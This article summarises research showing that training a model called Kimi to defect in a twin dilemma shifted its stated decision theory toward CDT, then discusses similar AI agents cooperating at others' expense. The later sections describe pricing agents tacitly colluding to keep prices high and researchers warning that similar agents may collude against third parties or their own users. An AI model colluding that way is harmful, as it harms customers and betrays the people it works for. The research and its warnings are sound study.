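After 70 rounds of training, Kimi had learned to defect, and its answers about decision theory had changed too. It was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Before training, Kimi never answered "yes" when asked whether it was irrational to cooperate with a twin. After training, it answered "yes" in 18 of 20 attempts.

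The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that developers train their models on anything so close to the twin dilemma. Developers do train models in settings with several agents, where the pressure may be weaker but the training much longer. Nobody has good estimates of how large the effect would be there, and further training might reverse it. The experiment still shows that a model's apparent decision theory can change as a side effect of learning to score well.

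### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Cooperation between agents can harm other people. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers cooperate by both charging $5, when competition would bring the price down to $2. Gemini responded to similarity scores in this game much as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two shops that used such a model to set prices could both keep them high without exchanging a message, and their customers would pay more.

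Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude in this way against third parties, or even their own users. They recommend using similarity signals only with safeguards against collusion and attention to everyone affected. Agents that decide alike may also make the same mistakes at the same time, which could be especially dangerous in financial markets.
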